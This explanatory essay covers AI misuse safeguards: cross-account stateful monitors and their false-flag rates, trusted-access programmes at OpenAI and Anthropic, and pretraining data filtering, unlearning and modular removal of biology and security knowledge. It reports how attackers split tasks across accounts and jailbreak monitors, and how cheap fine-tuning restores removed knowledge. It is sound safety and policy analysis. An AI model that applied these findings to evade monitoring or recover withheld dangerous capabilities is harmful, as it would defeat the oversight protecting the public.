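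The next test judged users instead of individual questions. The system keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious questions each user has ever asked. When the user asks another, a model reads the saved questions together and decides whether this person is trying to cause harm. If it decides they are, the system refuses everything they ask from then on.

With the trained Llama Guard as the judge, this raised the score only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. A history therefore seems to help mainly when the model can identify what the questions have in common. Both models are old, so a current one might do better still. The users were simulated, but the harmless ones also asked about dual-use subjects, which would make them harder to tell from attackers than the general public. But Brown and colleagues found that a determined attacker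 could still make false positives much more common.

### Comparing requests from different accounts

A monitor of this kind depends on each person having one account, but attackers can open several. In 2025, attackers used Anthropic's coding tool against thirty targets around the world and gave it only small tasks that looked like defensive work. Anthropic uncovered the operation later by combining evidence from separate sessions.

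Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor meant to do this while an attack is still going on. (Davis Brown is a lead author of both papers.) It is "stateful" because it remembers earlier requests, and it works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each new request from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks.
2. Another program turns the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses the list to group it with similar requests from other users.
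3. Each group keeps a store of its most suspicious requests.
4. If the new request looks fairly suspicious, or its group has collected enough suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

Most requests never reach the last step, so about 99% of them take hardly any longer than they would with an ordinary monitor.

The researchers hid simulated attacks among records of harmless coding and web conversations. They call an attack spread over several accounts a "campaign" and count it as caught if the monitor refuses any of its requests. The ordinary monitor in the table uses the same language model but judges each conversation alone.

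| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |

At the larger scale, the stateful monitor catches the same number of attacks while disturbing fewer than half as many honest users. It also catches attacks up to about 30% earlier, which matters because an attacker stopped at the last request has already completed most of the attack.

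The stateful monitor may work less well at the scale of a real service. It disturbed more harmless conversations when there were 100 of them for each harmful one than when there were 10, and Brown and colleagues report that its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. A real service presumably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The test also covered only computer attacks, using exercises from security competitions. But the judging model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and there is no reason to think it is the best available.

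Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor, knowing fully how it worked. The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people looking for one tend to try variants of the same idea from several accounts. But the researchers say it does not solve the problem, and that an attacker who works hard enough can still complete part of a task.

A system that groups strangers together may refuse a student's request partly because of what other people asked that afternoon. The student can't know this, and rewording an innocent question may not help if the suspicion comes from the rest of the group.

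### How often a flag is right

Like a filter, a monitor can be wrong in most of its flags because almost all conversations are harmless. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and take a million conversations:

- 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 85 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 4.30% of these, or about 43,000.

Only 85 of roughly 43,100 flags are correct, or about one in 500. At the ordinary monitor's rate of 9.01%, about one flag in 1,060 would be correct.

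This is only an illustration. Nobody outside the companies knows the true share of harmful conversations, and the 85% refers to campaigns rather than individual conversations. A campaign counts as caught after one refusal, so the monitor may miss many of the harmful conversations within it. If it does, the share of correct flags would be lower.

The high proportion of false flags limits what a company can reasonably do with them. At five minutes per flag, a person would need about 3,600 hours to review the flags from a million conversations. Closing accounts automatically would punish users for about 500 harmless conversations for every harmful one. A milder response, such as a slower second check or a handover to a weaker model, is easier to defend because it inconveniences honest users little. For even half of the flags to be correct, the monitor would have to flag no more than about 0.0085%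 of harmless conversations, about 500 times fewer than it does.

### What monitoring costs in privacy

A company can compare today's question with last month's only if it has kept last month's. Some businesses use AI services under "zero data retention", meaning the provider doesn't store their requests, which conflicts with monitoring over time. OpenAI said in April that its more permissive models for security work might come with limits on such arrangements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). OpenAI was most concerned about customers who reach the models through another company's platform, because it then knows less about who is asking and why.

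Security professionals who want fewer restrictions must let Anthropic retain their data, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). By default, they must also allow human review of automated flags, so an Anthropic employee may read a customer's work. Organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's strongest models can go without retention. Anthropic can still filter each of their requests, but it presumably has little history to compare them with.

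A security team's stored conversations may describe flaws in its own systems that it hasn't fixed yet, and anyone who stole the data could learn about them. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, but this was not yet generally available in November 2026.

These arrangements are for businesses. A monitor that compares accounts would need to process everybody's requests, including those of people asking about an illness or a divorce, and would still cover only one company's users. Companies could pool their records to catch someone who splits questions among several assistants, but a single file of what people ask all of them might well do more harm than the misuse it caught.

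### Trusted access at OpenAI

A company can monitor people's questions to try to infer their intentions. Under trusted access, it gives fuller capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Trusted access avoids the trade-off in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, whose theorem assumes that the defender and the attacker get the same advice.

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and expanded it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals verify their identity online, while companies ask an OpenAI representative to approve their teams. Both then get versions of the models that interfere less with security education, defensive programming and responsible research into flaws. People who also show that they work as defenders can ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security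 requests. It can analyse a program without its source code, which helps defenders work out what malware does.

Later that month OpenAI set out plans to extend the programme to government at every level. OpenAI also wanted to include smaller organisations such as hospitals, school districts and water utilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. In September it added a fund for them, described in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services in the United States and abroad.

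### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's paired models

Anthropic began with a much smaller group, giving Claude Mythos Preview to nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic invited about 150 more in June, from over 15 countries. Anthropic chose organisations for which losing control of their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

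Since June, Anthropic has also released its strongest models in pairs, with Fable for everyone and the less restricted Mythos for approved users. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came first, then the 5.1 versions. The newest pair appeared on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

With the models paired, an honest user's access depends on an application as well as on a classifier's prediction. The classifier still matters a great deal for everyone who hasn't applied. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with drops of about 60% in computer security and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks.

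On 6 October, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with an older scheme for security professionals. The combined Cyber Verification Program has three levels:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| What it unlocks | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised attacks on one's own systems, including writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
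| Main checks | Photo ID for individuals, registration details for organisations, a description of the work | Also evidence of the team's experience, and background checks on staff | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and a review with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Some activities, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden at every level. In November, Anthropic was taking more than two weeks to process Red Team applications because it had received so many.

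Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its access levels on ten simulated multi-stage attacks, with five attempts at each attack. For a user with no special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and 34 succeeded.

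So the levels separate people who need to attack systems from people who only defend them. The test doesn't show how often the safeguards interrupt permitted work by people with Defense Access, but Anthropic warns them that this still happens.

Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic had expanded shortly before it released the 5.2 models. Approval for security work does not loosen the biology safeguards. This seems sensible, since someone who tests bank networks has no obvious need for help with biological viruses.

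### Selling the result instead of access

A company can also let defenders benefit from a model without letting them ask it questions. In August, Anthropic put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Business customers can now use Mythos 5.2 this way even if they are not in the verification programme.

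Approved security firms can apply to do something similar. Their staff use Claude to examine a client's systems, and the client receives a finished report but never writes a prompt or sees the model's raw output. A firm may also build a defensive product whose users can't direct the model. Such a product resembles the ticket machine with forty numbered enquiries, because its owner decides in advance what people can ask. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model freely.

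This greatly reduces the number of people the company has to trust. It suits a task that is the same for everybody, such as scanning code, but is of little use to a researcher who doesn't know what the next question will be. A scan finds flaws in whatever code a customer submits, so the provider has to make sure the code is theirs.

### Who is left out

Trusted access may reach too few defenders to make much difference. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks says that when only 200 organisations have a capability, "it barely moves the needle for the industry" (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, 2026).

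Small organisations and poorer countries also seem to have been mostly left out of the June expansion. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India* lists Samsung, NATO, the bank-messaging network Swift and the owner of the New York Stock Exchange among the reported newcomers. Of the seven new countries it names, only India isn't rich.

Anthropic replies that many partners maintain software that others depend on. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in a program, a clinic in Malawi that runs the same program gets the fix too, provided somebody installs it. The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Of all the flaws found, Anthropic or its partners have so far rated more than 33,000 as high or critical in severity. But nobody is checking the clinic's own website or its badly configured network.

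The newer rules partly address these complaints. An independent researcher with a passport and a paid account can now apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund for open-source software. Red Team Access remains hard for small firms to get. Its requirements are reasonable for a tool that writes exploits, but a two-person firm in Nairobi will find them harder to meet than a bank will. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential needs at least a year of registered business, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Every applicant at that level must also state that it uses company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins.

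Some applicants can do nothing to qualify. In an October version of its help page, Anthropic said that it considers the legal environment an organisation works in and the risk that somebody could compel the organisation to hand over its access. It also said that it takes more care with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. A hospital's security team may be refused access because of its government's record. This is hard on the hospital, but a government that can order the hospital to share its account would get the same tool.

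### Stolen accounts and insiders

An identity check protects the public only while the person who passed it is the one asking the questions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that Claude's success rate with Red Team Access was effectively the same as its 67.6% with no safeguards. On tasks like these, a stolen Red Team account is therefore about as useful to a thief as a model with no safeguards.

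As an invented example, suppose 100 organisations each fill their 75 places, and each of those 7,500 people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having their account stolen in a year. We would then expect seven or eight stolen accounts a year. This is why the limit on places matters, and why Anthropic requires strong logins and short-lived digital keys. It relies on organisations to confirm that they have these controls.

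A thief who can pass the identity check with forged documents may not need to steal an account. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives 100 New Organizations Access to Mythos* (2026) cites a survey in which 58% of companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue had encountered AI-made documents or deepfakes in the past year. PYMNTS ran the survey with Trulioo, which sells identity checks and so benefits if the problem looks large. The figure counts attempts and doesn't show how many succeeded. Anthropic asks individuals for the physical document, and may ask for a live photograph taken with their phone.

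Insiders are harder to deal with, because everything they submit is genuine. A passport and a university post show who somebody is and what they know, but not what they will do later. In biology, vetting may even select the wrong people. The worrying cases that Anthropic described in September involved scientists, who are the most likely to pass a check of their qualifications and the best able to use an answer. Background checks will exclude some people with criminal records, but not people who have yet to commit their first crime.

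The usual reply is that a verified person has more to lose, because the company knows their name, can close their account and could tell their employer. This would deter many people, but probably not someone who expects to die in the attack or whose employer is planning it.

Trusted access and monitoring also support each other. Much of the harmless traffic that looks like an attack must come from honest defenders. Suppose half of the 43,000 false flags came from defenders who then moved to a verified programme. About 21,600 flags would remain, and 85 of them would be correct, or one in 250 instead of one in 500. The company could then justify being stricter with the remaining users.

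A larger share of the monitor's flags would be false inside the programme, because vetting would leave fewer harmful conversations to find. If vetting left one harmful conversation in a million, the monitor would be right about once in 50,000 flags. But the company could check a suspicious session by telephone instead of guessing, because a Red Team applicant with its own testing team has to name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance.

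### Companies as gatekeepers

AI companies currently decide who counts as a defender. Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, as saying that the company should not be among "the sole determinants of who gets access to our tools". OpenAI says it decides using objective criteria such as identity checks. That makes its decisions more predictable, but OpenAI still chooses the criteria.

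Applicants that Anthropic turns down may try again after seven days. Its terms let it narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. That gives it a lot of power over a firm whose business has come to depend on the model, particularly since Anthropic sells security products of its own.

Both companies partly rely on outside judgements. Anthropic accepts accreditation from several established bodies as evidence that a testing firm is genuine. For the highest level, it works with the US government, so a foreign electricity company needs a review involving that government before it can test its own grid with the fewest restrictions. The government is also not a neutral party, because it designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March as a result of their dispute over military use.

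Restricting access also works only while nobody else offers an equally capable model without restrictions. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, describes the present as a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen systems before advanced attack capabilities become widely available. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to match Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, possibly without equivalent safeguards. If that is right, the window for that model's abilities closes between December 2026 and June 2027, after which an attacker who fails Anthropic's passport check could use another model.

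## Can a system be made unable to answer?

Filters, monitors and identity checks all guard a system that can produce the dangerous answer. If it couldn't, an attacker wouldn't get that answer through a jailbreak or a stolen account.

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom remarked that an oracle limited to a narrow technical field is less of a risk than a general one. This makes sense given their main worry, that an oracle might talk its way out of confinement, because one limited to facts about steel would struggle to do so. Limiting the field is less reassuring against misuse, because a narrow field can still be dangerous. Biologists already use models that cover proteins and almost nothing else, and such a model may contain a lot of information about the proteins of viruses.

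They also cautioned that answering questions about human affairs may require general ability. To help an employee with a hostile coworker, a system needs to understand people, and the same understanding would let it work out how to make a coworker unhappy. Developers can hardly remove the knowledge of how to bully someone and leave the rest. They have concentrated on technical subjects, mostly biology, where they hope to remove dangerous knowledge from an otherwise general system.

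### Leaving it out of the training text

A language model first learns from an enormous collection of text, in a stage called pretraining. Data filtering removes dangerous material from that collection, so the model never reads it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their filter worked in three steps:

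1. A language model read 24,453 documents related to biological threats and listed their key terms.
2. A program searched every training document for those terms and passed any document with fewer than two of them.
3. A small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

For most of the training text, they skipped the last step and removed everything the word list caught, about 8.4% of the documents. They then trained some models from scratch on the filtered text and others on the same amount of unfiltered text.

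O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for weapons knowledge without being dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer to the biology questions scores 46%, whereas random guessing should score 25%. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model evaluated each answer separately. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge and common sense hardly changed.

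Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The model scored 33.7% on WMDP without filtering and 30.8% with it, with no significant loss on harmless tests. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they measure from the 25% that guessing would give. If the models guessed whenever they didn't know, the unfiltered model knew the answers to about 12 questions in 100 and the filtered model about 8. Because the unfiltered model knew so little, the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that knows a lot.

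Filters can also work on single tokens, which are words or parts of words. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. They hid only the medical tokens in each document, or stopped the model from learning to predict them. When they hid the tokens, their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The models trained with token filtering scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse in biology, but not measurably worse in other subjects.

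A model that lacks the relevant knowledge may still answer, though. One of these models explained that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. A developer would want the model to decline such questions, and Rathi and Radford found that hiding words during training made this easier to teach. Some researchers had expected filtering to make it harder, because a model might need to know a danger in order to recognise it. After the same refusal training, the models trained with hidden words refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and refused few others. Models trained without whole medical documents did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

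### Erasing it afterwards

A company that discovers a new danger after training can't filter it out without training again, which is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge from the finished model instead. WMDP, published in 2024, introduced the best-known method, RMU. It trains the model further to keep its internal numbers the same on harmless text while pushing them towards a random pattern on forbidden text, which is meant to leave the model unable to make sense of the subject.

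Rathi and Radford used RMU on medicine, and the model at first predicted medical text much worse than their filtered models did. They then fine-tuned all the models, training them further on medical text. To catch up with an ordinary model, the RMU model needed about a thirteenth as much text as the model whose medical words had been hidden.

This suggests that unlearning mostly hides knowledge instead of deleting it. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. They also found that circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The filtered models learned nothing about biological threats from the same articles. A firm that adapted an open-weight model to its own paperwork could therefore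 undo circuit breaking by accident, but not filtering.

### Confining it to a part that can be removed

Filtering depends on finding the dangerous text, and nobody can label billions of documents without mistakes. A method called gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to make the mistakes matter less. Normally, each piece of text a model reads slightly adjusts parameters throughout the model. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed this as follows:

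1. They reserved a small part of the model for biology.
2. When the model read text labelled as biology, only the reserved part could change.
3. When it read some of the other text, they switched the reserved part off, so that the rest learned to manage without it.
4. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

The test used a very small model, with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. At any given level of other knowledge, it knew less biology than models trained on filtered data. But it needed about 6% more training to reach the same general knowledge.

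The method does best on unlabelled text. In a separate test, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model that had read children's stories in English and Spanish, with a fifth of the Spanish left unlabelled. The model read 144 million tokens of this unlabelled Spanish. After the researchers deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, it knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many. Once the reserved part had begun to specialise in Spanish, most of what the model learned from the unlabelled Spanish seems to have ended up there too.

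Shilov and colleagues also measured how much biology text each Wikipedia model had to read before it knew as much biology as an unfiltered one:

| Method | Text needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 |
| Confining biology and deleting it | 92 |

Wikipedia supplied about 137 million tokens of biology. Someone who wanted to restore the missing knowledge therefore had to repeat roughly two thirds of the original training, unless the developer had used RMU.

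*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects. The model has a shared core and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. An operator can switch each module on or off, so one training run gives sixteen versions of the model. Filtering would require a separate training run for each version.

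In a model with 800 million parameters, switching a module off removed about as much knowledge as filtering did and barely affected the core. The same pattern held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between what filtered and unfiltered models knew about the removed subjects widened with size. When half the training text had no labels, the new method removed knowledge much better than filtering did. With the modules off, the model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. Much of predicting any text depends on grammar and common words, so the 60% figure probably overstates how much the model still knew about those subjects.

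This would suit trusted access. A company could serve virologists with the virology module on and everyone else with it off, so a jailbreak on an ordinary account could extract little virology. It could also delete the module before publishing an open-weight version. But Roland and colleagues have not tested whether the modules still work as intended after a company trains the model to be a helpful assistant. Their test of relearning was also mild, using about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used.

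### Models of proteins and genomes

Developers of biological models have preferred filtering training data to other safeguards. Evo 2 was trained on genomes, but not on those of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. This made it substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but little worse at other tasks.

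Both models are open-weight, so anyone can train them further. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Black and colleagues, who trained Evo 2 on some of the missing viral genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. Nobody could tell how much of the safeguard this undid, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with.

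Maiwald and colleagues therefore trained their own pairs of protein models, one with viral proteins in its training data and one without, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One test scored how closely the models' rankings of mutations by effect matched laboratory measurements, with 1 being a perfect match. At the largest size, leaving out viral proteins lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.124 and did not affect the score on other proteins. In the three smallest models, it made no significant difference to the scores on this test.

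The effect was uneven across virus families. Most of the average loss came from retroviruses, the only family with a clear loss at the largest size. Filtering caused almost no loss on some other families, perhaps because even the unfiltered model had never learned much about them.

Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. In *Deep Ignorance*, restoring what the filter had removed took up to 300 million tokens of training. O'Brien and colleagues rightly called this more than ten times the resistance of earlier safeguards, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that it would cost less than $100.

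An attacker may have to spend more on suitable text than on computing. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP researchers spent over $200,000 on their questions and documents, which are only a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. A real collection might be harder to assemble because it takes expertise to know what belongs in it. This argument holds for text that is scarce or scattered, but not for viral proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are in public databases.

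How long a model stays ignorant may also depend on accidental features of its internal structure. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that leaving out the data does not by itself guarantee slow relearning, and reports that the *Deep Ignorance* models can lose their advantage. *DETER* (2026) starts from filtering and tests whether a developer can use the excluded text during pretraining to make the subject harder to learn later.

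All of this concerns models that people can download. An attacker can't retrain a closed model unless its owner sells that service, and then the owner can inspect the data the attacker submits. A safeguard that a little retraining would undo may still be worth having on a closed model.

### When the asker supplies the missing text

A model can get missing facts without retraining, because the asker can put them in the question or a search tool can fetch them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with a thousand questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models did badly without the summary but, like the unfiltered models, did well when they had it.

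This follows from the claim that almost any task can be put as a question. A filter limits only what the system contributes, and the asker may supply the rest, since a question can be as long as a textbook. Circuit breaking complements filtering because it made the models worse at using dangerous text included in the question. But no combination O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

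They doubt that this weakness matters much, because someone who can find the right paper can read it himself. That is true for their questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary. The argument is less convincing when someone has forty papers he can't follow, because a system that explained them would still help him.

### Can a strong reasoner rebuild it?

A model might also work out the missing facts from what it was allowed to learn. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) gave an early sign that this can happen. The researchers trained a model only on distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris, though no training document had named it. Other models trained on single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. If a censor had deleted every mention of Paris's location, the model could still have inferred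 it from the distances.

*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) reached a more sceptical conclusion about how well models combine facts they learned separately. Both papers are over two years old, and the Paris result came from a model that answered without writing out any reasoning. Current models can recall one fact, write it down, recall another and compare them, so they can probably rebuild more than these papers found.

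How much a model can work out from the information a filter leaves in must depend on the subject. The ship's sailing date followed from the tide tables, and Dobson and Selden's bomb design followed largely from published physics. If a filter had removed the secret documents but left the physics, a model would only have had to repeat their work. But a model can't work out the combination of a particular safe by reasoning.

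Much of biology is more like the safe, because what a mutation does to a virus is often a fact that somebody has to measure. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this in their second-largest models. When they removed data on only some viral families, the models got worse at those families and hardly changed on the others, which suggests that knowledge of one family did little to make up for missing data on another.

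The researchers also trained the largest filtered model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed. This closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. The unfiltered model also improved when given the same training, so the filtered one stayed behind. This is still a partial recovery if the concern is what a model can do rather than how it ranks against another.

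Computer security looks like the worst case for filtering. A program's flaws follow from its code, so a model that understands code well enough to write it can look for them, even if the developer deleted every article about hacking from its training data. To remove that ability, the developer would have to give up the model's skill at programming, which is much of what customers pay for.

### Where dangerous knowledge ends

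One WMDP question is about which virus-based carriers deliver genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. A doctor developing a gene therapy needs the answer, but it could also be misused. Any filter that removes the answer to prevent misuse also keeps it from the doctor.

Researchers have to decide which subjects count as ordinary knowledge, and their choice affects how good the results look. O'Brien and colleagues checked that their models still knew school and college biology, but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with the forbidden questions. This was sensible, but it means that "no loss of ordinary ability" doesn't cover a medical student revising virology.

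Filters that use little compute also remove plenty of text that no one considers dangerous. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98% of the dangerous documents, but at that setting only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly harms a model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. When they added a second classifier that had earned the top score in their trials, the model's score on weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. They had graded their classifiers on documents written by a language model, and they suspect that real documents were too different.

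Finer tools may help somewhat. Rathi and Radford's filter uses the words on both sides to decide whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computing, and it can keep the rest of a page that mentions a disease once. *Bergson* (2026), a software library that traces a model's abilities back to its training data, estimates which words taught a model something. Removing the words it identified harmed a model's performance on biosecurity questions 21 times as much as removing words at random. Neither tool would help with the gene carriers, where the same words are both useful and dangerous. Roland and colleagues accept that when two abilities overlap enough, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly with any method.

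The overlap would matter less if only a few people needed the disputed knowledge. Most users never ask about gene carriers, and could use a model without that module for years without noticing. The doctor could apply for the full version. Someone would still have to decide whom to trust, but for far fewer people.

### Other people's models

A company that filters its training text can keep dangerous information out of its own model, but not out of its competitors' models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. If the best closed model refuses to answer or lacks the information, an attacker may therefore need to wait only a few months to download a similarly capable model without that limitation. The estimate is about overall ability, however, and open-weight models may be further behind, or not behind at all, in any particular dangerous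 subject.

The lag would be less worrying if the developers of open-weight models filtered too. Many do, including Meta with Llama 3 and Google with Gemma 3, but O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that no leading developer said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. A single developer that doesn't filter can supply everybody. The models already published will also stay available whatever companies do next, although they will look weaker each year.

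Filtering still helps here. Chen and colleagues' classifier had to scan an entire collection of training text, but O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, so the computing required is a poor reason not to filter. If most developers filtered their training data, an attacker would have to use an older or weaker model, or find the missing data and retrain a better model on it.

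### Keeping the data out of reach

If an attacker needs particular data to restore a model's knowledge, the people who hold that data could stop publishing it openly. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed controls on the most worrying pathogen data in 2026, and the protein experiments provide some support for this approach. Since the models depended on data from each viral family, controls on a few families could keep models from learning about them without making the models much worse at the rest. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and may need to be combined with controls on access to the data or the models.

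Such controls would come too late for the sequences already in public databases, because people have copied them many times. The controls could still cover new measurements, such as large experiments on how mutations change a dangerous virus. These are probably also the data a model is least able to infer. But the controls would make work harder for scientists who now share data, often with colleagues in countries whose laboratories might struggle to pass a security check.

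O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to let those scientists keep using AI on the restricted material. A company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge, store that knowledge in a separate database, and let the model read the database only when answering a trusted user. The model could then help a virologist because of the weakness they had found, which is that a filtered model can use whatever text it is given.
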